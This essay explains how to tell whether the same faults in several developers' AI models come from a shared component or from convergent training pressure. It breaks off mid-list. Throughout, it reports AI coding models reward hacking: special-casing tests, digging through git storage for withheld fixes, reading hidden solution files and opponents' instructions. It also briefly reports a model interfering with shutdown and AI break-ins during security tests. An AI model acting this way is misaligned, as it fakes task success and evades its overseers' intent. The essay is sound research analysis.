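# Telling a common cause from convergent training pressure when several AI developers' models misbehave alike

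## Two explanations for the same fault in several developers' models

Large language models from different developers sometimes misbehave in the same way. For example, coding models from rival companies may special-case tests, which means writing programs that return what the visible tests expect without solving the general problem. Their chat models may also be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. An investigator who finds the same fault in three developers' models needs to know whether there is one thing to fix or three.

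The same misbehavior in all three developers' models could have a *common cause* or come from *convergent training pressure*. A common cause is an identifiable component, such as a dataset, a training task from an outside vendor, or a piece of test software, that entered the training or testing of all three developers' models. Correcting it would reduce the misbehavior in all of them. Under convergent training pressure, the developers share no such component, but each has built its own training setup around a similar objective, and each setup rewards the same misbehavior. A vendor can repair a shared dataset once, but each separately built setup needs its own repair, so a wrong diagnosis can leave the fault in place.

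*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes such a case. Gui gave nine coding models from six developers three attempts at each of 20 hard repair tasks from three open-source projects (the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui had removed the real fixes from the projects' version history and cut off the network, so the models could not find them. Nearly every model searched for them anyway. Typically a model first tried an honest repair. When that stalled, it searched the history for the later change containing the fix, then the raw storage of git (the version-control software), then the whole file system. Different developers' models used similar sequences of commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the clear exception and did almost no such searching.

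Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training tasks that leaked the answer. That may well be right, but the developers could have used the same leaking tasks or different ones with the same flaw. Gui studied the models' behavior without access to their training records, so the study leaves that question open.

### How developers make a model, and where outside material enters

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the public internet, so different developers' corpora overlap. The developer then trains the model on human preferences. People, often contractors for outside data companies, rate or compare answers, and the developer pushes the model toward the answers they favor. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on graded tasks, which uses *RL environments*. Each environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and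 a grader that scores the attempt. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever it did in the high-scoring ones.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and startups that build training environments. Older data-labeling firms and the developers' own teams also build environments, and sellers offer them either to one customer exclusively or to several. Sales to several customers are the most obvious way for one flawed environment to reach several developers' models, though free public collections can also spread it. Developers also turn models' successful attempts at tasks in these environments into worked examples for supervised training, so a flaw can affect models that never trained in the environment itself.

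The flaws matter because a grader checks only a stand-in for what its designers want. *Reward hacking* is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and a *hackable environment* is one whose grader rewards such a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with heavy RL training, and found that R1-Zero hacked substantially more on the same tasks. This suggests that the RL stage caused the difference, at least for this pair.

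Hackable environments also turn up inside a single company, without a shared supplier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the company's production environments, during which reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. It resumed from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the behavior began.

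### Propensity and trigger

Training gives a model a *propensity*, which is how often it behaves in a given way when the situation allows it. A *trigger* is the feature of a situation that brings out that behavior. In Gui's runs the trigger was difficulty, since the models rarely searched for answers on easy problems.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) treats propensities as hidden properties that a researcher infers by changing the situation. In one of its examples, a model interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or a carefully crafted scenario may be able to push it into almost any behavior. The raw rate of interference is consistent with both explanations. Varying whether the model faces a threat, and observing how its behavior changes, helps to distinguish them.

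In their statistical model, the log-odds of misbehavior equal a baseline for each model and environment, plus a separate term for each of 12 features of the situation. Two developers' models can therefore misbehave equally often overall but respond to different triggers. An investigator who compares only the overall rates would treat this as a single fault, though there may be two.

### The correction test

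The exact test for separating the two explanations is what would happen if someone corrected the suspected shared item and each developer then repeated the affected training with everything else unchanged. If the fault would shrink in every developer's models, the item is a common cause. If each developer's own training would bring the fault back, the cause is convergent training pressure.

Let *p* be the rate of misbehavior in one developer's current model and *q* the rate after the developer corrects the item and retrains. The item is a common cause only if *q* is clearly below *p* at every developer under investigation. If *q* stays close to *p* everywhere, the item is not sustaining the fault. If *q* drops at only some developers, the item is a cause at those developers, and the fault needs another explanation at the rest.

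The retraining clause matters because a propensity can outlast the conditions that produced it. Gui's models kept searching for leaked fixes in an environment that had none. Someone who repaired a leaking environment and then tested the existing models without retraining them would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that the environment had not caused the fault.

The test also concerns what a repair would do, which can differ from how the fault arose. If a purchased environment first taught a model the shortcut but the developer's own environments reward it too, removing the purchased environment changes little, so the test points to convergent pressure. That result is correct for choosing a repair but incomplete for assigning responsibility.

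A common cause need not affect every model equally. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes supervised training experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized a propensity to hack coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The same training material can thus produce a strong tendency in one model family and a weak one in another, so Claude Opus 4.8's near-clean record does not prove that its developer never used a leaking environment that others used.

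The hardest part of the definition is probably "identifiable thing". Gui explains that builders of repair tasks usually copy a project's full repository and reset it to a date before the fix. Resetting only moves a pointer, and the later changes, including the fix, can remain in git's storage until someone prunes them. Two companies that never exchanged a file can produce the same leak this way. This counts as convergent pressure even though both use git, because git is working as designed and each company has to clean its own copies. If both companies had used the same faulty script to prepare their repositories, the script would be a common cause.

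### A defect and a link

Reliability engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in backup equipment. If two pumps each fail independently once in every thousand demands, both should fail together once in a million. Real pumps fail together more often because they share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a room that floods. Engineers investigating a common-cause failure therefore look for both the defect and the link that carries it to several units. A bad seal ordinarily disables one pump, but it can disable them all if every pump was fitted with seals from the same bad batch.

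An investigator of AI models also has to establish both parts. There is plenty of evidence of defects in training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one RL training run, counts 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. SWE-Gym, a public collection, exposed the real fix through git history, and SWE-rebench V2, another public collection, returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. A coding environment from MiMo, Xiaomi's model project, left reference solutions on a git branch inside the sandbox.

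Anyone could have trained on these collections, so a link is possible, but the investigator still needs to know which developers used them and whether they cleaned them first. *Maco-RL* (2026) and Xiaomi's own *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) report that their models also retrieved existing fixes instead of deriving them. A shared public dataset and the copy-and-reset routine would explain those reports equally well.

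A link between two developers doesn't explain a fault their models share unless it passed on a relevant defect. For example, the developers may have bought training environments from the same vendor for years, but this doesn't explain the fault if those environments never rewarded it.

### Mixed cases

Sometimes a shared trigger acts on propensities that the developers' models acquired separately. In the 2026 break-ins during outside cybersecurity tests, a misconfigured third-party environment left internet access open, but Anthropic also blames its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Correcting a shared test environment prevents the incidents it makes possible, so the environment passes the correction test for those incidents. But the correction doesn't change the models, which could behave the same way if they found a different opening. An investigator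 therefore has to state whether the test is about the incidents or the propensity behind them.

In other cases a shared defect matters only because every developer's objective rewards exploiting it. The leaked fix in SWE-Gym is an example. The leak would do little harm to a developer that used the collection only to train a model on carefully written repairs, but a developer that runs RL on the collection and rewards any attempt that passes the tests will reward the model for finding the leak. The model learns to exploit the leak only when both the defect and the objective are present. The correction test correctly identifies the collection as a common cause, but the same objective will reward exploiting the next leak, whatever its source.

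### Rival explanations to exclude first

Before weighing the two explanations, an investigator should make sure that a real fault has occurred several times independently. The *harness*, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and scoring during a test, can make different models appear to share a fault. In Gui's study, all nine models inspected the installed software packages on one task. Gui's scheme listed this among the most severe forms of cheating, but the task was to repair a broken build, and Gui judged the inspection to be ordinary engineering. A less careful scorer would have recorded cheating by every model. Claude Opus 4.8 had no other hits under the same harness, so the harness alone cannot explain the rest of the findings.

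Test designers can also create agreement between models by searching for it. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in their first scenarios and had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. They tried the changes on randomly chosen models and settings, because a scenario tuned to make one model misbehave in one situation gives a distorted picture of what provokes the misbehavior.

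Another possibility is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If developer B distilled developer A's model, B's model may have picked up the fault from those outputs, and the two cases should count as one observation. Repairing A's environments would not help B until B replaced the copied outputs. Something similar can happen between one company's earlier and later models. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a forum essay that its author labels speculative, suggests that reasoning records from discarded hackable environments may have stayed in later training mixes, where new models learned the habit from them.

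Coincidence is a further possibility, because someone who compares hundreds of behaviors across dozens of models will find some matches by chance, and capable models resemble one another anyway. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The possible reasons it gives include overlapping training text, similar preference training and similar architecture. To judge whether a match is surprising, an investigator needs a *null model*, which is a statement of how much agreement to expect if the models share nothing relevant to the fault.

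### Why recurrence alone does not decide

Suppose the fault is real and has appeared independently of distillation. Two causal diagrams can still end in the same observation. The common cause looks like this:

One leaking environment → training at developers A, B and C → the same shortcut in all three models.

Convergent pressure has three separate chains:

- A's own environments → A's training → the shortcut in A's model.
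- B's own environments → B's training → the shortcut in B's model.
- C's own environments → C's training → the shortcut in C's model.

Models from different developers can develop very similar habits even if their training shares no components. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes one way this could happen. A model that runs out of honest ideas could report that it is stuck, but many training environments may contain no simulated user to receive the report, so only further attempts can earn reward. Where environments do include such a user, their builders may disagree about when giving up is correct. Persisting no matter what is then the one habit that earns reward in nearly every environment. The author has no direct evidence about the quality of these simulated users.

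The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a finding favors one explanation over another. It is the finding's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing the shortcut at all three developers is 0.9 under a common cause, 0.8 under convergent pressure and 0.05 under coincidence. Seeing it at all three then favors either of the first two explanations over coincidence by a factor of at least 16. But the ratio between those two is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so an investigator who started at even odds between them would move only to 53% for a common cause and 47% for convergent pressure.

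An observation is stronger evidence if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. If all three models looked for a file whose odd name occurs only in one vendor's environments, the chance of that might be 0.3 under a common cause and 0.01 under convergent pressure, a likelihood ratio of 30.

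## How much agreement to expect when nothing is shared

Before choosing a null model for the agreement between several developers' models, an investigator has to check that the models show the same behavior under the same kind of measurement.

### Measuring the same behavior in the same way

A comparison of two models' rates of misbehavior can mislead if any of the following differ:

- the task set, since models take shortcuts more often on harder tasks;
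- the harness, since a model can open files, edit tests or search a project's history only if its tools allow it;
- the opportunity to cheat, since a shortcut may lie in plain view in one test and several folders deep in another;
- the number of runs, since rare behavior appears only in large samples;
- the rule for judging a violation, since one scorer may count opening an answer file and another only submitting its contents.

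Developers' published figures seldom match on all of these. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organizations use different protocols, attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions. The attempt budget alone can greatly change the figure reported for a model. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs will misbehave at least once in 64% of batches of 20 runs, so one tester could correctly report 5% and another 64%.

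Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put 12 models through a single test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena. It consists of 21 text games with planted shortcuts, and software records whenever a model uses one. All 13 single-player games have a hidden file containing the solution, and five of them also have a bug in their source code that a model can exploit. In the eight two-player games, a model can read its opponent's instructions or edit them. Each model played five runs of every game, with three consecutive games in each run, and a run counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut in any of the three. These are the rates for half of the models:

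| Model | Read the hidden solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |

Across all 12 models, reading hidden solutions has a correlation of about 0.01 with exploiting bugs and about 0.18 with reading the opponent's instructions. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behavior in another.

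The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Each model had 25 runs for the bugs, five in each of five games, and 10 hacked runs out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 61%. Noise of that size pulls measured correlations toward zero. Still, the results are reason enough not to treat "reward hacking" as a single fault. An investigator who finds that o3 reads solution files and GLM-5.1 reads its opponent's instructions has found two behaviors that may have different sources.

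Roth and colleagues ran further experiments on five of the models, varying one condition at a time. Hacking mostly rose with difficulty, for example when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A puzzle that defeats a weak model may be easy for a strong one, so even an identical task set doesn't give every model the same trigger. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate for all five models but did not bring it to zero. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the hidden file, and once they had used it they almost always used it again. A tester who stopped after one game would have recorded a much lower rate.

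This test counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, although the standard instructions never forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. A shared habit of looking around the file system would therefore count as shared cheating.

### Why separately written programs fail together

If the measurements match and three developers' models take the same shortcut on the same tasks, how surprising is that? Software engineers faced this question when they tried to make critical systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and says people have started experimenting with it again now that language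 models can write the versions cheaply. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what to expect if the teams share nothing but the task. Imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Now pick two programmers independently. On that one input, the chance that both programs fail is θ(*x*) times θ(*x*), because neither programmer influences the other. To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

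P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the rate at which both programs fail would equal the first term alone, the average failure rate squared. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally likely to make a program fail. Otherwise the two programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, because the same inputs are hard for both programmers.

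The effect can be large. Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the remaining 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so if failures were independent across programs, two programs would both fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.51% of inputs, about seven times as many, even with no shared component. If the first program fails on an input, the second has about a 43% chance of failing on it too, although it fails on only 5.9% of inputs overall. The gap is wider with three programs, which all fail on 1.25% of inputs, about 61 times the rate expected under independence.

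How much the failure rate varies between inputs matters much more here than its overall level. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected from independent coins. They also tried a more realistic case, using assumed numbers because nobody had measured the real ones. No programs failed on 99% of inputs, and only one in ten failed on even the hardest inputs. A vote among five versions then reduced failures about a hundredfold, whereas it would have reduced them more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently.

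The same reasoning applies to AI developers if θ(*x*) is the chance that a developer's training setup produces a model that takes the shortcut on task *x*. Gui's coding models rarely searched for leaked fixes on easy problems and often did so on hard ones, so θ varies widely between tasks. An investigator should therefore expect several models to cheat on the same hard tasks, even if their developers share nothing.

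The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair can differ from it. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two independently written programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. This limits the formula's use for AI, because there are only a handful of leading developers and they are not a random sample from a large population.

### An experiment with 27 programs

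In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported the first large test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They also gave each finished program its own acceptance test of 200 random cases, because a common test could have removed the same faults from all of them.

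Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

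The results do not support the suspicion that students at one university had learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different people get them wrong in the same way. They do not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment and revised.

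The programmers did all share the same specification, the Pascal language and a supplied function for comparing numbers, which limited the precision further. The cosine mistake caused failures partly through that function, so this fault had a partly shared cause. But it can't account for many of the coincident failures, since it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The result still calls for caution because the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson themselves warned that it might not extend to other applications. But the experiment does show that a tenfold excess of joint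 failures can arise when programmers work separately.

### Developers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same population of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Input *x* then has two failure probabilities, θ_A(*x*) under method A and θ_B(*x*) under method B, and the formula becomes

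P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard under both methods. If they are, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than under independence. Littlewood derives the same possibility for a related model of hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

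The earlier example shows how much this can change the baseline. If the failure rates stay the same but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for method B, each program still fails on 5.9% of inputs, but the two fail together on only 0.11%. That is less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent, and about a twenty-third of the rate when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

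The expected agreement depends on how alike the developers' training methods are. If three companies all reward a coding model for passing visible tests, the three models will tend to cheat on the same tasks, and a high rate of agreement needs no further explanation. The same agreement would be more surprising if one of the companies had rewarded something quite different. Small differences in method probably don't reduce agreement much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

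Testing also affects how much agreement to expect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if AI developers all looked for misbehavior with the same public benchmarks, because the faults that remained would tend to be the ones those benchmarks miss.

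### Shared errors among language models

Language models also make the same mistakes more often than a simple baseline predicts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer, using only the questions both got wrong.

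Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would agree one third of the time if they chose among those options at random. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, random choice would give 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict.

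Random choice is a very weak null model because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wrong option attracts 75% of all errors on a question and the other two attract 15% and 10%. When two models that share nothing and follow these odds both err, they would agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's argument would lead us to expect the average on HELM if some wrong answers are much more persuasive than others, so that average doesn't prove that the models share components.

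Differences between pairs of models are more informative than the average. Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which characteristics go with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while having both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy added about 13.5. Strong models from different companies thus tend to make the same mistakes. Shared training data could be responsible, but strong models also make few errors on easy questions, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a very persuasive wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

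A few pairs agree far more often than the rest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. For comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one based on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Tempting wrong answers alone seem unlikely to produce such a match, so it would be worth checking whether this pair shares a common component.

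The way a study measures error can create agreement by itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, but these depend on its definition of an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). All three models face the same outcome, so the same number is subtracted in all three errors.

Two forecasters with no information and no connection can still make strongly correlated errors. For example, they might choose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions of which 40% resolve as yes. Each forecast then has a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625, and the outcome has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0625), or about 0.79. This is within the range that the study reports for GPT-4o, Claude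 and Gemini.

The reported correlations therefore can't establish whether the three models are related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is sound only if the human figures come from the same measure on similar questions. A better test would calculate the correlations separately for questions that resolved as yes and questions that resolved as no. Within each group the outcome is constant, so any remaining correlation would come from the forecasts themselves.

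### How the choice of null model changes the verdict

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a null model that allows for difficulty. They borrowed it from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(*a* × *s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated *s*, *d* and *a* from the data, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and checked whether the remainders were still correlated across models.

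Assuming that every item was equally difficult made most models appear strongly correlated, much as in earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations sharply and made some slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent similarity between models comes from some questions being easy for all models and others hard for all of them.

In their second experiment, however, Jo and colleagues fitted the same null model to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share architecture and training data, and found no correlation beyond noise. As they added other developers' models to the analysis, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They saw the same effect in a setting they controlled, with 40 random forests (a standard type of prediction program) trained on one set of income data. The random forests seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, and their similarity became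 visible only after other types of program were added to the comparison.

The analyst has to estimate an item's difficulty from the same models whose similarity is in question. If every model in the sample fails an item because of a shared flaw, the item looks hard, and only results from models without the flaw can show that it isn't. An investigator who compares just the three models under suspicion could therefore miss a common cause, and should include models from developers that probably never used the suspected component.

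Adding detail to the null model makes this problem worse. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can make the AI models look independent, whatever their pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the analyst gives every item its own list of which models will fail on it, which leaves no agreement to explain. Analysts can't tell from the data alone how much flexibility is right. Jo and colleagues advise them to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the null model may account for, and then to check whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable choices.

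Jo and colleagues got different results from the two leaderboards. For HELM, which covers mainly companies' proprietary models, a single scale of ability described the results well, and they could not say whether the models were independent or all alike. The more varied open models at Hugging Face formed two clusters. These corresponded to the models' provenance, meaning their contributors, families and development pipelines, rather than to their accuracy or specialty in particular subjects. That correspondence is much better evidence of a shared cause.

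### Tracing excess agreement to a source

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and models from unsuspected developers special-case the tests on 5% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. A typical model then does so on 16 of the 100 tasks. If the chance were 16% on every task, three independent models would be expected to all special-case the same task about 0.4 times. Using the separate rates for easy and hard tasks raises that number to about 4.3. An overlap of four or five tasks among the three suspected models therefore needs no further explanation, but an overlap of 12 is far more than difficulty predicts.

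A common cause could produce this excess. For example, all three developers may have trained on an environment that taught their models a trick that works on those 12 tasks. But differences among the hard tasks could also produce it. If 12 of them offer an obvious shortcut that every model takes and the other eight offer none, unrelated models would also cheat on about the same 12, and the average rate on hard tasks would still be 60%. The investigator can test this by checking which tasks the unsuspected models cheat on. If they cheat on the same 12, the tasks explain the agreement. If they spread their cheating across all 20, the suspected group has something in common that the others lack, though it could still be a similar objective instead of a shared component.

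One more term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows why outputs alone can't go further. Let *Z* stand for the state of a component that both developers use, such as whether a widely sold environment leaks its answers. For a given state, the two developers train independently, and θ(*x*, *Z*) is the chance that either one's model takes the shortcut on task *x*. Averaging over tasks and over the possible states gives

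P(both misbehave) = (average rate)² + variance between tasks + variance due to *Z*

The middle term covers tasks that are tempting whatever the state of the component, so it includes convergent training pressure. The last term is the common cause's contribution. But the environment either leaked or it didn't, so an investigator sees only one state of *Z* and can't distinguish a task that became tempting through the leak from one that was tempting anyway.

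*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) draws a related distinction for models that learn from a single dataset. Some joint failures come from the randomness of each training run, and repeating the training with fresh randomness makes it less likely that every model fails. Others come from the dataset. If it contains no examples of a rare group of people, every model trained on it may misjudge that group, and retraining on the same data will not help.

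Separating the two terms therefore requires a case in which the component was different. This could be a model from a developer that never used the component but had otherwise similar objectives and tasks, or a model retrained without it. In the outputs themselves, the most promising evidence is arbitrary details that no task rewards, because difficulty would not lead unrelated models to share them.

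## What the details of a behavior reveal about its source

Models hard-code a test's expected outputs because doing so earns reward. Any developer's training could teach this shortcut, since it is often the quickest way to pass. But suppose two developers' models also begin every hard-coded answer with the same odd and useless comment. Reward doesn't explain the comment, so both models probably got it from a common source. A shared detail can therefore be strong evidence of a common cause if it is arbitrary, but it is weak evidence if it helps the models score.

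### Copied errors and inherited traits

Textual critics have used the same distinction since the nineteenth century. They often need to work out how several handwritten copies of a lost original are related. Shared mistakes are more useful for this than shared correct wording, which doesn't help because, as Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum's *Common errors method* explains, the common ancestor of all the copies already had it. Paolo Trovato's chapter in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020) dates the first systematic use of this principle to 1872, when Gaston Paris published his edition of the *Vie de Saint Alexis*.

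Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from three manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One has *omnia* ("all"), which the context requires, and the other two have *divina* ("divine"). If other errors show that neither of these two derives from the other, both probably descend from a lost manuscript that already had *divina*.

The inference fails if two scribes could easily have made the same mistake independently, which textual critics call polygenesis. For example, when two nearby lines end in the same word, a scribe's eye may jump from the first to the second and skip the text between them. Many scribes did this, so two copies with the same gap need not be related. Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum's *Error, indicative or significant* gives two requirements for a useful error: copyists are unlikely to make it independently, and later copyists can't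 easily correct it. Few errors meet both perfectly, so some scholars weight errors by how strongly they suggest that copies are related.

Biologists face a similar problem when species share a trait. Dolphins and sharks both have streamlined bodies because that shape helps an animal swim fast, although dolphins are mammals and sharks are fish. This is convergent evolution, and the resemblance is weak evidence of shared ancestry. Shared features that have no use are stronger evidence. Humans and chimpanzees can't make vitamin C, and the gene they would need is damaged in the same ways in both species. The damage helps neither species, so the best explanation is that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Guinea pigs can't make vitamin C either, but their copy of the gene is damaged differently because they lost the ability separately.

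If two developers' models both write code that special-cases a test, this shows that both were in a situation that favored doing so, since special-casing helps the code pass. An identical useless comment is better evidence of a common source, because two models are unlikely to arrive at the same useless detail independently.

### Weighing a detail

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the investigator starts with a 20% chance that the cause is common rather than convergent pressure, which is odds of 1 to 4.

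| Finding in both developers' models | Probability under a common cause | Probability under convergent pressure | Likelihood ratio | New odds for a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded expected outputs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.32 to 1 |
| An identical odd phrase | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 7.5 to 1 |
| No identical odd phrase | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.18 to 1 |

The hard-coded outputs are very likely if there is a common cause, but finding them raises the chance of one only from 20% to 24%. The odd phrase is much less likely to turn up, though it raises the chance to 88% if found. If the investigator looks for such a phrase and finds none, the chance falls only to 15%, because a common cause often produces no odd phrase.

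The result depends most on the figure of 0.01, which is also the hardest to defend. If the phrase is fairly common in public code, the probability under convergent pressure might be 0.1. The ratio would then be 3, and the new odds 0.75 to 1. Models from unsuspected developers can again serve as the comparison. How the investigator found the phrase also matters. Someone who compares 200 odd phrases, each with a 1% chance of matching by coincidence, should expect two matches. It is safer to pick the phrase from one batch of outputs and then check for it in a new batch.

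Investigators can also go wrong by multiplying the ratios of several details. Suppose the two models share the odd phrase and also the same misspelling in the line below it. If each detail has a ratio of 30 on its own, multiplying them gives 900. But the correct calculation takes the second detail's probabilities given that the first is already present:

ratio for both = ratio for the phrase × ratio for the misspelling, given the phrase

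If both lines come from one template, a model that picked up the phrase probably picked up the misspelling too, however the template reached it. The misspelling might then have a probability of 0.9 under a common cause and 0.6 under convergent pressure. That gives the misspelling a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the two details together a ratio of 45.

### Benchmark fixes that models know by heart

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce material from these tasks.

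OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the Django project, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A skilled programmer could work out what the code should do, but would have little chance of guessing that name.

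To test for memorization more widely, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the real fix and the tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the same information out of one of the three target models. It could vary its prompts and write the opening words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new, task-specific detail the target had produced. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's researchers read the published examples.

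The examples are not equally strong:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It produced details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.
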